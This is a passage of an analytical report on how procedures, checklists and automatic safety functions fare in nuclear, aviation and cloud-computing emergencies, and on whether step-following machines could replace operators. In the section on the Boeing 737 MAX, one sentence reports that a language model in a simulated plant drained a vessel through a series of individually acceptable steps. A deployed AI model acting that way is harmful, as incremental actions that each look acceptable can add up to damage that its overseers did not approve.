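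The third study counted departures from procedure by six Swedish crews, defined as deliberate actions that the current step did not call for, including carrying out a later step early. About 60% of these actions benefited the plant. Some of the rest did harm, but Massaiu doesn't say how many, and others may have made no difference. Crews that departed more often did not perform better or worse than the others, but more of the better crews' departures succeeded.

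Massaiu attributes the bad decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and to unfamiliarity with how a plant behaves in unusual accidents. Simulator training usually covers only about the first hour of an accident, when the written guidance is most detailed. *Identifying resilience in proceduralised accident management activity of NPP operating crews* (2014) recommends training that goes beyond teaching adherence and connects the procedures with the rest of the operators' work.

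A crew can also get into trouble by only partly thinking a problem through. *Naturalistic decision making in process control* (Massaiu, 2018) describes an analysis of 74 decisions by four crews dealing with burst steam-generator tubes. When a crew moved to the wrong procedure, the guidance was almost always loose, and the crew had usually started to think about the problem, failed to form a view of the whole situation and gone back to following steps literally. The researchers chose these four crews because they had the most difficulties, so the pattern may not hold for others.

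### How far the simulator results can be trusted

These studies used small samples. If three of eight crews miss a leak, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 9% to 76%. The 38 cases in Roth and colleagues' experiment came from 22 crews, most of which appeared twice. Both of Halden's Swedish studies used crews from a single plant.

The choice of scenarios matters more. Roth and colleagues timed symptoms so that crews would miss a transition. The American study at Halden used scenarios designed so that literal compliance would leave important tasks undone. As expected, strict crews did worse on those tasks. They also handled the rest of the emergency worse, which is more informative but doesn't prove that strictness was the cause. Massaiu notes that less capable crews tend to follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them, so their difficulties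 may partly explain the strictness.

The experiments also don't show how often procedures fail to fit. Massaiu cites reviews of significant events at nuclear plants, and most of those events involved unusual conditions such as faulty instruments or several failures at once. But an event is more likely to become significant if something unusual happens, so the reviews may not include emergencies in which a crew followed the steps and nothing else went wrong.

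### The case for strict and computerised procedures

The main argument for following procedures strictly is that people who improvise can turn a manageable fault into a serious one, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the pumps. A written criterion can also lead a crew to act correctly despite a mistaken belief. At the second plant Roth and colleagues studied, one crew had dismissed a leak and started injection only because plant conditions later met a criterion on the foldout page.

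Operators also make simple mistakes when following paper procedures. In the runs without feedwater, three of 20 crews overlooked a transition and continued with the wrong procedure. All three noticed within two steps, because the next action made no sense in their situation. A program that evaluated the condition correctly would have made the transition.

The NRC's *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* (1995) tested software meant to prevent such mistakes. The software displayed the steps, helped operators keep their place in several procedures at once, and monitored selected readings. Eight teams of two licensed operators used it on a scaled-down reactor facility at North Carolina State University. Each team handled two accidents, a small coolant leak and a burst steam-generator tube, using paper procedures for one and the software for the other.

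With the software, the teams made half as many errors during the accidents, even though they had practised with it only briefly, but they took longer to start responding. In normal operation, the software made no difference to speed or errors.

This is a large improvement, but the way the researchers counted errors probably exaggerates it. They defined one best order of steps for each accident and counted any deviation as an error, including looking ahead. Several operators said the software prevented them from looking ahead, which they could easily do on paper. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, some crews looked ahead to check whether their current path would lead to the cooldown procedure. The NRC's result is good evidence that software helps people follow a procedure that fits. However, the test did not include an accident for which the prescribed order was wrong, and the operators still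 made the decisions.

### Three views of what procedures are for

Roth and colleagues set out three views of emergency procedures, and each has different consequences for a machine that only follows steps.

On the first view, procedures should give detailed guidance for every contingency, so if a crew has to improvise, the text is defective and should be rewritten. Once the text was complete, a machine could work alone. Some of the defects in these experiments were easy to fix, such as the mistake about radiation in the steam lines. A machine could also solve part of the timing problem by rechecking every earlier transition once a second, which no crew could do. It would have noticed the late radiation in the auxiliary building. But its designers would need rules for when two procedures applied at once, and they would have to connect the emergency procedures to guidance kept elsewhere, such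 as the separate procedure for the contaminated cooling system.

On the second view, procedures can sometimes be slow or inefficient as long as they prevent damage to the core, and improvising is undesirable because a crew may make things worse. A machine that only follows steps would be acceptable if every path through the procedures ended in a safe state and the plant could tolerate what happened on the way. Roth and colleagues thought that the procedures in their experiment would have protected the core, but only after a large loss of coolant in some runs and a reactor water level below 40% in others. This is a prediction, because they stopped the exercises before that point. Anyone using it to justify an automated system would also have to show that the machine could not get stuck in a loop like the one between the two pump procedures.

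The third view is that nuclear plants are too complicated for anyone to foresee every emergency, so operators must understand the purpose of each step and adapt it when necessary. Roth and colleagues favour this view, although they concede that their results alone don't settle the matter. Massaiu also considers it the most realistic, but notes that some crews lack the knowledge it requires. After Three Mile Island, plants added a technical adviser to each crew, partly to provide an independent opinion. The adviser found the way out of the loop. But Massaiu reports that these advisers often help the crew follow the procedures instead of questioning them.

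If the third view is right, a machine that only follows steps needs at least a way to recognise that the steps no longer fit, so that it can call someone. One simple rule could stop the machine when it reaches the same step a second time with nothing resolved, and another could stop it when its next action would undo one it has just taken to restore a vital function. These rules would have caught the loop and the feedwater valves but not the leaking relief valve, because until the water level began to rise, each reading was what a crew cooling its plant would expect.

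## How aviation checklists fail when their assumptions do not hold

Aviation checklists have to be short because an airline crew may have less than four minutes for a whole emergency and can reach a safe state only by landing. By comparison, nuclear crews in Roth and colleagues' simulators needed at least half an hour on average before they began cooling the plant. To keep the checklists short, their writers leave out most of what they assume about the aircraft, the fault and the people on board.

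### What a checklist does well

When an alert sounds, one pilot normally flies while the other finds the matching checklist, reads each step and carries it out. The checklist's main benefit is that the crew doesn't forget a step. According to *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a NASA study by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), this matters most in an emergency, because stress narrows people's attention to whatever looks most threatening and reduces the number of facts they can hold in mind. One crew with a pressurisation problem at night had trouble reading its checklist because nobody had thought to turn up the cockpit lights.

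Memory is unreliable even without stress. In *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian cites an experiment in which pilots made many errors recalling emergency steps they were required to memorize. She also describes crews in simulators who struggled to multiply a landing distance by a factor between 1.1 and 1.725, and some instructors told them just to double the distance.

A computer would get that sum right every time, and on some aircraft computers already share the work. Sensors detect the fault, a screen shows the matching checklist, and the system marks a step as complete once the pilot has done it, for example by pressing the right button. Burian (2006) noted in *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation* that civil aviation did not then use automation to carry out the steps, so any account of what a machine would have done in the accidents below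 is inference.

### What the authors take for granted

For her study of checklist design, Burian interviewed more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies or accidents, watched a similar number of pilots in simulators, and reviewed checklists from more than 30 manufacturers and airlines. She found that designers often relied on assumptions they had not examined.

One assumption is that the crew will choose the right checklist. When an engine stops, its oil pressure falls. Crews in simulators have often responded with the checklist for low oil pressure instead of the one for a lost engine. Like an event-based nuclear procedure, the checklist helps only if the crew has already diagnosed the fault.

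The crew also has to find the right checklist. Burian (2014), in *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, examined 11 sets of checklists and found between 162 and 383 checklists in each handbook. Between 13% and 36% of them had no alert to direct the crew to them. In 1980, all 301 people on board Saudi Arabian Airlines flight 163 died after a fire. The crew had spent several minutes looking for the cargo-fire checklist in the "Abnormal" section of the handbook, but it was in the "Emergency" section.

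A computer would have found that page at once, but it could still run the wrong version of a checklist. Two of the three Airbus A320 handbooks in Burian's 2014 study had about ten checklists that crews should use instead of the ones the aircraft displays. Only four of these exceptions appeared in both handbooks. A computer that ran whatever the aircraft displayed would use the wrong checklist in every one of these cases unless someone had loaded that airline's list of exceptions.

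In other cases the crew has no suitable checklist. In March 2000, a Boeing 737 was climbing after takeoff when the captain's and first officer's instruments began to show different speeds and altitudes. The captain's readings then disappeared. He could find no checklist for this, but the weather was good and the crew returned safely. Mechanics found damage to an external vane that supplied data to the captain's instruments.

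Good weather gave that crew another way to judge what the aircraft was doing. A machine that depended on the faulty readings would have had no other way, and a 1996 accident shows the danger. According to Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, a blocked tube on a Boeing 757 sent a false airspeed to the captain's display and to the autopilot. The autopilot raised the nose by 18 degrees and the automatic throttle cut the power, which would have been the right response if the speed had been real. The pilots agreed that the backup display was correct but never used it to fly the aircraft by hand, and the aircraft crashed.

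Checklists can also omit when to perform a step. *The Emergency and Abnormal Situations Project* (Burian, Dismukes and Barshi, 2003) describes a DC-9 that approached Nashville in January 1996 after trouble with its landing gear. Following the checklist, the crew had pulled two circuit breakers to make some of the aircraft's systems switch to their flight settings. The checklist's "Approach and landing" section included a step to reset the breakers, without specifying when. The crew reset them about 100 feet above the ground. The systems switched to their ground settings and raised the spoilers, panels that reduce the wings' lift. The aircraft hit the runway hard enough to lose its nose wheel, bounced, and landed safely at the second attempt.

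A longer manual included the instruction to reset the breakers while taxiing, but the airline had trained its pilots to use only the short handbook in an emergency. An automated system following the same handbook would probably have made the same mistake, perhaps at a higher altitude, where the fall would have been worse. Its programmer might have prevented the mistake by asking exactly what "approach and landing" meant, which the pilots had no time to do.

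### Textbook emergencies and the rest

Burian, Barshi and Dismukes studied how crews cope when such assumptions fail by reviewing 107 reports that pilots and others had filed with the voluntary US Aviation Safety Reporting System. They called an emergency "textbook" if it generally involved a single malfunction, crews had practised it thoroughly in simulators, and a good checklist existed. Of the 22 textbook emergencies, 19 (86%) went well, compared with only six (7%) of the other 85.

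The researchers warn that these shares are not rates for aviation as a whole, because people usually file a report when something has gone wrong. If crews reported every badly handled emergency but only one in ten of those that went well, the true shares handled well would be 98% for textbook emergencies and 43% for the others. This kind of bias could therefore greatly exaggerate how often unusual emergencies go badly, but it would not by itself create the gap between the two groups.

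The counts also can't separate the effects of the checklist, practice and the number of faults, because textbook emergencies differ from the rest in all three. The crew was not always responsible for the unsuccessful outcomes, since those 79 cases include problems with other people's actions and with the checklists themselves.

### The Casner experiment

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. They kept the type of emergency the same and changed only how familiar it looked. They used three events that every airline pilot practises. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) lists these as an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

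In an experiment described in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 pilots responded correctly when emergencies unfolded as they do in training. When the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, the pilots took longer to respond and frequently struggled or made critical errors, even though they had already shown that they knew the procedures. Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills don't teach pilots to recognise an emergency in its various forms.

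A later simulator experiment by Lana Kinney and David O'Hare found a similar difference among 22 pilots. According to Diarra and colleagues, 45.5% of pilots crashed or tried to land on water after an unexpected engine failure, while none crashed when they expected it. In *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, Kinney (2018) tracked pilots' eye movements during such emergencies. Their attention narrowed after an unexpected engine failure, and in an unexpected stall their gaze suggested that they had not recognised what was happening.

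A program would avoid only the first of these problems, because it doesn't panic or stare at one dial. But if its designers wrote its trigger for the kind of stall that pilots practise, it could fail to recognise another kind, much as the pilots did. Pilots can partly overcome this with practice. Landman (2018) found that varied, unpredictable simulator training helped them with unexpected situations. Designers could test a program in the same way, but they would still have to think of the variations.

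### Swissair 111: not enough time

On the evening of 2 September 1998, the pilots of Swissair flight 111, an MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva, noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit. At first they could not tell whether it came from a fire or the air conditioning. About 20 minutes later the aircraft crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada investigated the accident and estimated that the crew's smoke and fire checklists could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete, according to Burian's study of design assumptions. Most of the steps were for finding the source of the smoke. The instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport if the smoke persisted came last in the second checklist the crew would probably have used.

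Putting the landing last makes some sense if most smoke is harmless. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes cite a count of cargo-hold smoke alarms on American aircraft between 1994 and 1999 that found 200 false alarms for every real one. If crews landed at once after every alarm, they would make 200 unnecessary emergency landings for each real fire. Some of these landings would be at unfamiliar airports, and passengers can get hurt in an evacuation. Landing after every alarm would be worthwhile only if an early landing in a real fire prevented more than 200 times the harm an unnecessary one causes. It might when a few hundred lives are at stake, but perhaps not when someone could quickly check the alarm.

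Crews have very little time once a fire is serious. The Canadian investigators looked at 15 in-flight fires over 31 years and found that an average of 17 minutes passed between the crew's discovery of the fire and the crash, ditching or forced landing. Half of the crews had less. A 30-minute checklist is therefore too long for a fire that the crew can't control. The sample did not include fires that crews put out, so it can't be used to estimate how often a long checklist works.

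A machine that followed the same checklists exactly would presumably have done worse than the pilots, who did not wait for the last step and were heading for Halifax within about five minutes of noticing the smell. The machine could have worked the switches faster, but finding the source of smoke means turning off part of the aircraft's equipment and waiting to see whether the air clears, and a computer can't shorten that wait. It would probably still have been searching when the aircraft crashed. The pilots' early diversion probably made no difference, because the investigators thought even an immediate one was unlikely to have saved the aircraft, but in a slower fire the extra minutes could be decisive.

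One remedy is to put exits at several points in a long checklist, so that the crew can abandon it and concentrate on landing. Burian's example is an exit for when the situation is "uncontrollable". A pilot can judge that, but a machine would need a measurable condition, such as a temperature or a number of failed systems, and the checklist's author would have to choose it before knowing what the fire would be like.

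### US Airways 1549: not enough height

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of birds soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines of the Airbus A320 lost almost all their thrust. The aircraft had climbed to only about 3,060 feet. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the captain switched on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. He then took over the controls and asked the first officer for the checklist for losing both engines. The aircraft landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds.

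The three-part checklist was designed for an engine failure at high altitude, where an aircraft can glide for many minutes. The first officer began the first part, but the aircraft was flying below the best speed for restarting the engines, and both pilots realised they were too low to reach that speed even by diving. They never completed the checklist.

All 155 people on board survived, although five were seriously injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) that the crew's decisions contributed to everyone's survival. Two of those decisions did not depend on the checklist. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, which kept the flight computers' full protections working, including one that the NTSB says guards against a stall. He also chose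 the river over an airport, which gave the people on board the best chance of surviving.

Unlike the crew, a machine restricted to the checklist would have started the auxiliary power unit only when it reached that step, and it would have had no basis for choosing a river, though this is again inference. If its designers had made the restart speed a condition for continuing, it might have dived to reach that speed and lost the altitude the captain needed. It also could not have found out that restarting was hopeless. NTSB staff noted that the sensors on commercially available engines could show only that a problem existed, not what kind of damage the engine had suffered.

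The captain had difficulty holding his intended speed on the final approach, which contributed to a hard landing and damage to the fuselage. A program that could hold a chosen speed precisely might have landed more gently once someone had decided to land on the river. The crew also relied on automation, because the stall protection that the captain preserved is a computer function.

The NTSB asked the FAA to require checklists for losing both engines at low altitude. A machine following one might do well the next time this happens. But the NTSB made the recommendation after an accident had shown that such a checklist was needed, and it does not address other emergencies that existing checklists fail to cover.

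### Qantas 32: too many faults at once

The crew of Qantas flight 32 had dozens of problems and plenty of time to deal with them, unlike the crew of flight 1549, who had almost no time to deal with one overwhelming problem. On 4 November 2010, an engine on the Qantas Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore, and pieces of its turbine cut through the left wing, damaging wiring, hydraulics and fuel tanks. The aircraft could still fly, but its display system, called ECAM on Airbus aircraft, produced dozens of messages, each with its own actions.

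Five pilots were on the flight deck, including two who were there to check the others. They kept the aircraft near Singapore while they worked through the messages. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the initial procedures alone took about 50 minutes. The pilots followed many of the instructions but questioned some. Several messages called for moving fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, but the pilots decided against it because they were unsure whether the fuel system was intact. They landed safely, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

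Each fuel instruction made sense for an aircraft with a fuel imbalance and intact tanks, but not for one with holes in its wing. A machine that executed every message exactly would presumably have finished in far less than 50 minutes, and it would have tried to pump fuel through a damaged system, possibly into a leaking tank. Nobody knows how much harm that would have done, and it might have had no effect if the pumps or valves had lost power.

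A machine would need some way to connect the fuel message with damage elsewhere in the wing before it could reject an instruction. A designer could add a rule to stop all fuel transfers after an engine bursts, but the tanks sometimes remain intact, and the aircraft may then need the fuel. The pilots avoided this problem by treating the messages both as instructions and as evidence about the aircraft. Mohrmann and Field (2017) argue in *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* that crews often use systems such as ECAM to diagnose a fault, although the displays are poor substitutes for a diagnosis.

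Their experiment recreated this kind of conflict for 14 two-pilot crews in simulators. The oil in the right engine began to overheat, and if the crew kept the power high, ECAM displayed an instruction to shut that engine down. Then lightning struck and damaged the thrust control of the left engine. In the usual landing modes, this left the crew with either almost full power or almost none from the left engine, depending on whether they had extended the landing gear or the slats on the front of the wings. Shutting down an overheating engine is reasonable when the other one works normally, but here the crew also had to consider keeping it running, or restarting it, against the displayed instructions.

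Eleven of the crews had learned a strategy for such situations: stabilise the aircraft, deal with immediate threats and make a short-term plan, then alternate between working out what was wrong and acting on it. Training alone did not produce the behaviour the researchers wanted, and sometimes had the opposite effect. Crews that spent more time managing uncertainty tended to perform better, but the link was not statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons. Because only three crews were untrained, the experiment could have missed a real benefit from training. But it gives little reason to assume that an ordinary crew would question an instruction as the five pilots over Singapore did.

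### When the checklist was right

Crews also cause accidents by departing from sound checklists. In May 1996, an air-conditioning unit cut out on a Boeing 727, and the flight engineer responded without consulting the checklist. He should have closed a valve that lets air out of the cabin, as a machine following the checklist would have done, but he opened it. The aircraft rapidly lost pressure, and the captain, the flight engineer and a flight attendant on the flight deck briefly lost consciousness. The first officer, who had put on his oxygen mask at once, made an emergency landing.

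Later that year, a fire broke out in the cargo of a FedEx DC-10. The flight engineer seems to have misunderstood one step of the fire checklist and left out two others. As a result, the cabin was still partly pressurised on landing, which delayed the crew's escape. But one deliberate departure from the rules was sensible. When the first officer began slowing to 250 knots, the legal limit below 10,000 feet, the captain urged him to keep the speed up because the fire was out of control. A program that could operate the controls would probably have completed every step of the checklist, but if it had also obeyed the speed limit, it would have reached the runway later.

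Pilots can also mishandle emergencies they have practised. In 2009, the crew of Colgan Air flight 3407 received a warning of an approaching stall. Kinney recounts that the correct response is to lower the nose and apply full power, and that the first officer had practised such recoveries between 600 and 1,000 times. The captain pulled the nose up and increased the power to only 75%. The aircraft crashed into a house, and 50 people died. Pilots are expected to perform this procedure from memory, and a program that recognised the stall correctly would have performed it. The Aerospace Industries Association found enough cases of pilots mishandling a single, harmless engine fault to warrant a separate study.

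The crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 in 2000 is harder to classify. The crew had trouble with the horizontal stabiliser, the part of the tail that keeps the aircraft level, and completed every relevant checklist without fixing it. They kept experimenting, which appears to have made the aircraft harder to control, and it crashed into the Pacific. A machine that stopped at the last step would not have experimented, but it would still have had to land an aircraft with a jammed stabiliser. Few checklists tell a crew what to do when the steps don't work. Burian recommends adding that advice, and warnings against further troubleshooting where it could be dangerous.

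The NASA reports suggest a rough limit on how much exact execution of checklists could help. Only three of the 82 badly handled emergencies were textbook cases, where a machine following the checklist would most clearly have helped. A machine might also have helped in some of the other 79, where the crew misread a usable checklist, skipped steps or could not find it. In the rest, the checklist was wrong, incomplete or missing, so a machine would have followed the same faulty steps or had none to follow.

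## Automatic functions that already act without a human

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have used automatic shutdown systems for decades. These systems act without human approval, although they use far less information about the plant than an operator would. Engineers accept this because the task is narrow and they can estimate how often the system will fail to perform it.

### A shutdown system step by step

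Suppose a chemical plant steadily feeds liquid into a vessel, where it reacts and gives off heat. The ordinary control system keeps the pressure near 6 bar by adjusting the feed and the cooling. The vessel can withstand 15 bar, and a separate shutdown system acts at 10 bar.

The shutdown system has its own pressure sensor, which sends an electrical signal to a small computer called a logic solver. The logic solver compares the signal with the 10-bar limit several times a second. While the pressure is below the limit, it supplies power to a device that keeps compressed air in the feed valve, and the air holds the valve open against a spring. At 10 bar, the logic solver cuts the power, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve. The reaction runs out of material and the vessel cools. The valve stays shut until a person resets the system.

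The plant is safe when the valve is closed. The spring also closes the valve if the power fails, someone cuts the cable or the air leaks out. Those faults interrupt production but endanger nobody. The dangerous faults would keep the valve open when the pressure rises, as a valve stem that has rusted in place would. Nobody would notice such a fault in normal operation, because the valve is supposed to be open then.

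A failed cooling pump, a faulty controller and a wrong ingredient can all raise the pressure, and the system closes the feed in each case without needing a diagnosis. It works like a symptom-based procedure with one symptom and one step, so it can deal with some causes that nobody listed. But closing the feed won't stop the pressure rising if enough unreacted liquid has already collected in the vessel, so the vessel also needs another layer of protection, such as a relief valve.

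### Calculating how often it fails

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
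| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Engineers call a single chain of sensor, logic and valve a channel. A channel's average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2, where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The chance of a hidden failure is zero just after a successful test and grows steadily to about λT just before the next one, so the average is half of that.

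If an automatic safety function has 0.000001 dangerous failures an hour and is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failing on demand is 0.00876/2, or about 0.0044. That is about one failure in 228 demands, which is within safety integrity level 2. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, about 23 times as often.

The result depends heavily on the tests. Monthly tests would lower the probability to about 0.0004, in the range for level 3. If the company postponed the test until the third year, perhaps because testing required stopping production, the probability would rise to 0.013, which is only level 1. The test also has to cover the whole chain, because checking only the logic solver's signal won't reveal a rusted valve.

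A second channel helps less when a single cause can disable both. If either channel could close off the feed and the two failed independently, the average probability of failure would be (λT)²/3, or about 0.000026. If one in ten dangerous failures disabled both channels at once, for example because the same corrosive liquid attacked both valves, the probability would be about 0.00046, which is about 18 times as high.

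These calculations cover only equipment that breaks at random. If an engineer enters 100 bar as the limit instead of 10, the system will fail every time. IEC 61508 therefore also sets requirements for how companies design, program and check such systems, so a low calculated probability of failure isn't enough to qualify a system for a level. The formula also doesn't estimate how often the pressure will rise for a reason that closing the feed can't fix.

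### Automatic reactor shutdown

In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. The protection system typically measures each important quantity, such as pressure, through four separate channels. If two of the four readings exceed the limit, circuit breakers cut the power to the magnets and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds, stopping the chain reaction. Because a shutdown requires any two of the four channels, one faulty channel can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

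This part worked at Three Mile Island.

At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, however, both breakers failed to open on an automatic signal. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The breakers were the same type and had been poorly maintained in the same way, so having two gave little protection. The manual switch worked because it also operated the breakers through a second coil, which the automatic signal did not use. The operator was a good backup in this case because the manual switch could bypass the part that had failed.

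After a shutdown, the reactor core still needs cooling. Regulators limit how far a plant's safety case can rely on operators to start that cooling quickly. German standards require automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of any accident the plant is designed for, and British practice uses the same figure. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets shorter minimum times before operators can be relied on, which depend on the kind of accident and where the operator must act. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, which uses gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, needs no operator action for 72 hours.

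These rules limit what designers may assume, but operators can still act sooner. Half an hour doesn't look excessive, since the crews in Roth and colleagues' simulators took longer than that on average to start cooling the plant down.

### Reactors that need no operator for safety

In 2026 the United States adopted rules for reactors whose safety doesn't depend on operators. The NRC (2026) announced the final rules, known as Part 53, in March, and they took effect on 29 April. The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a section of the online code of federal regulations, sets five conditions. The plant must meet its safety limits without human action, and a risk analysis must confirm this. An analysis of how the plant divides work between people and machines must not assign any necessary safety function to people. No important human action may be needed even as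 an extra layer of protection. Credible human errors must not be able to disable the safety features.

This last condition requires more than making operators unnecessary. At Three Mile Island, the automatic pumps could have cooled the core without help if the operators had not cut them back.

According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, Part 53 also lets a plant adjust its output automatically to match demand if suitable safeguards are in place, which older rules do not allow.

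Another proposal, Part 57, would go further for microreactors and other small designs. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) sets two main limits on which reactors qualify. In the worst accident the applicant must analyse, nobody outside the site may receive more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly what an American gets from natural sources in three years. The reactor may also contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium, compared with about 70 to 150 tons in the large reactors the NRC examined.

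The design must also have passive cooling that works if the main cooling system fails, and its power must fall by itself when the temperature rises. If the plant can stay within the radiation limit without operator action, the NRC would classify it as "operator-independent", and its owner could then run it remotely or autonomously. The NRC also proposes a schedule for counting the fuel at sites with no staff.

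Even for a plant that should be safe without anyone, the NRC would keep a person available for novel conditions. Only licensed operators could work the controls, and they would have to be able to shut the reactor down immediately. They could also depart from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency to protect the public. The NRC doesn't expect them to have much influence on a release of radiation, but it wants them to have this authority because it "cannot predict every possible scenario".

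Power Magazine reports that Part 57 could allow one licensed operator to oversee a fleet of reactors. If a regional power failure disturbed them all at once, she could face an alarm flood, although no reactor should need her help to stay within the radiation limit.

An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final Part 57 rule, which was still a proposal in late October. At that time, Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order was a different rule, which lets applicants reuse evidence from government reactor projects.

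The case for Part 57 is that it reduces H, the harm of a bad run, so much that a supervisor has little left to prevent, and it doesn't rely on the automation showing good judgement in an accident. Whether H is that small depends on the accident analysis and on whether the plant continues to match it for decades. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* broadly supports the proposal, but asks how the NRC would make sure that operators remain unnecessary throughout a plant's life. It also points out that remote operation changes how people detect and correct problems, and may create new kinds of human error while removing others. The fuel limit is also only a rough measure of danger, and the NRC has asked for comments on replacing it with a limit based on heat.

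### What makes these functions acceptable

The shutdown valve and the falling control rods share five features. First, each has a measurable trigger, so nobody has to interpret the situation before it acts. Second, each can take very few actions, so engineers can study every one in advance. By contrast, a program that chose among ten actions at each of five steps could produce 100,000 different sequences.

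Both also lead to a known safe state. This makes mistakes tolerable, because an unnecessary shutdown usually costs money but does little harm. It also gives some protection in novel conditions, since the same state is safe after many different faults, including some the designers never considered.

Independence from the normal controls matters because the fault that causes an emergency might otherwise also disable the response. Regular tests find failures that would stay hidden until the function had to act.

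Without these features, a supervisor would have to judge whether to act, reject dangerous actions and notice broken equipment herself. But the features are easier to achieve in a chemical plant than in an aircraft, because an aircraft can't simply stop.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose rise more easily when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS. When a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control column, but MCAS acted again if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches.

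The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly corrected it. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

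MCAS had a measurable trigger and only one action, but pushing the nose down does not put an aircraft near the ground in a safe state. The limit on each activation also did not limit the total movement. One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, so two activations without correction could move it close to the end of its range. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, a language model similarly drained a vessel through a series of steps that were each acceptable.

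Unlike the chemical plant's shutdown system, MCAS had human supervisors, the pilots. Boeing assumed they would recognise the unwanted movement as a familiar fault and correct it within seconds. But the NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other warnings that a faulty angle sensor could produce, such as a false stall warning and conflicting speeds on the two pilots' displays. The same bad reading therefore triggered MCAS and distracted the pilots who were supposed to correct it.

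Supervision did work once. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit cut off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser, and completed the journey. The Ethiopian crew cut off the motor too, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing had effectively assumed that q in p × q × H was close to 1, but q depended on who was in the cockpit and how quickly they acted.

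Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide in March 2019. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree is reasonable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

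On 19 and 20 October 2025, programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other companies, together disrupted services in its Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours. Each program followed its own rules, and none received a false reading at the start.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the programs that maintain the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service. Other computers find DynamoDB through DNS, a directory that translates names into numerical addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new list of addresses, called a plan. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install the latest plan in the directory. The copies run in separate locations so that the work can continue if one fails.

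Suppose the first Enactor picks up plan 100, checks once that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts installing it unusually slowly. Meanwhile, the Planner produces many more plans, and the second Enactor quickly installs plan 150, then starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans. At that moment, the first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main directory entry and, relying on its outdated check, replaces plan 150 with plan 100. The clean-up then deletes plan 100, which is now in use, and leaves the entry empty.

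Every computer that needed to look up DynamoDB in that region then failed to connect. The deletion also prevented all the Enactors from installing another plan, so the automation could not repair the error. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the problem and another 107 to restore the directory.

Running the Enactors in separate locations protected AWS against losing one, but all three could still change the same entry. The trigger was measurable, but the Enactor measured it too early. AWS also had no safe state for the directory to return to, such as the last plan that had worked. A simple safeguard would have been a program that checked a plan's age again at installation and refused to leave the entry empty.

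The outage then spread to the system that manages AWS's physical servers. This system had lost track of many servers while the database was unavailable. When the database returned, the system tried to register them all again, but there were so many that registrations expired before it could finish, which created more work. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming requests and restarted some of the machines, which cleared the backlog in a little over an hour.

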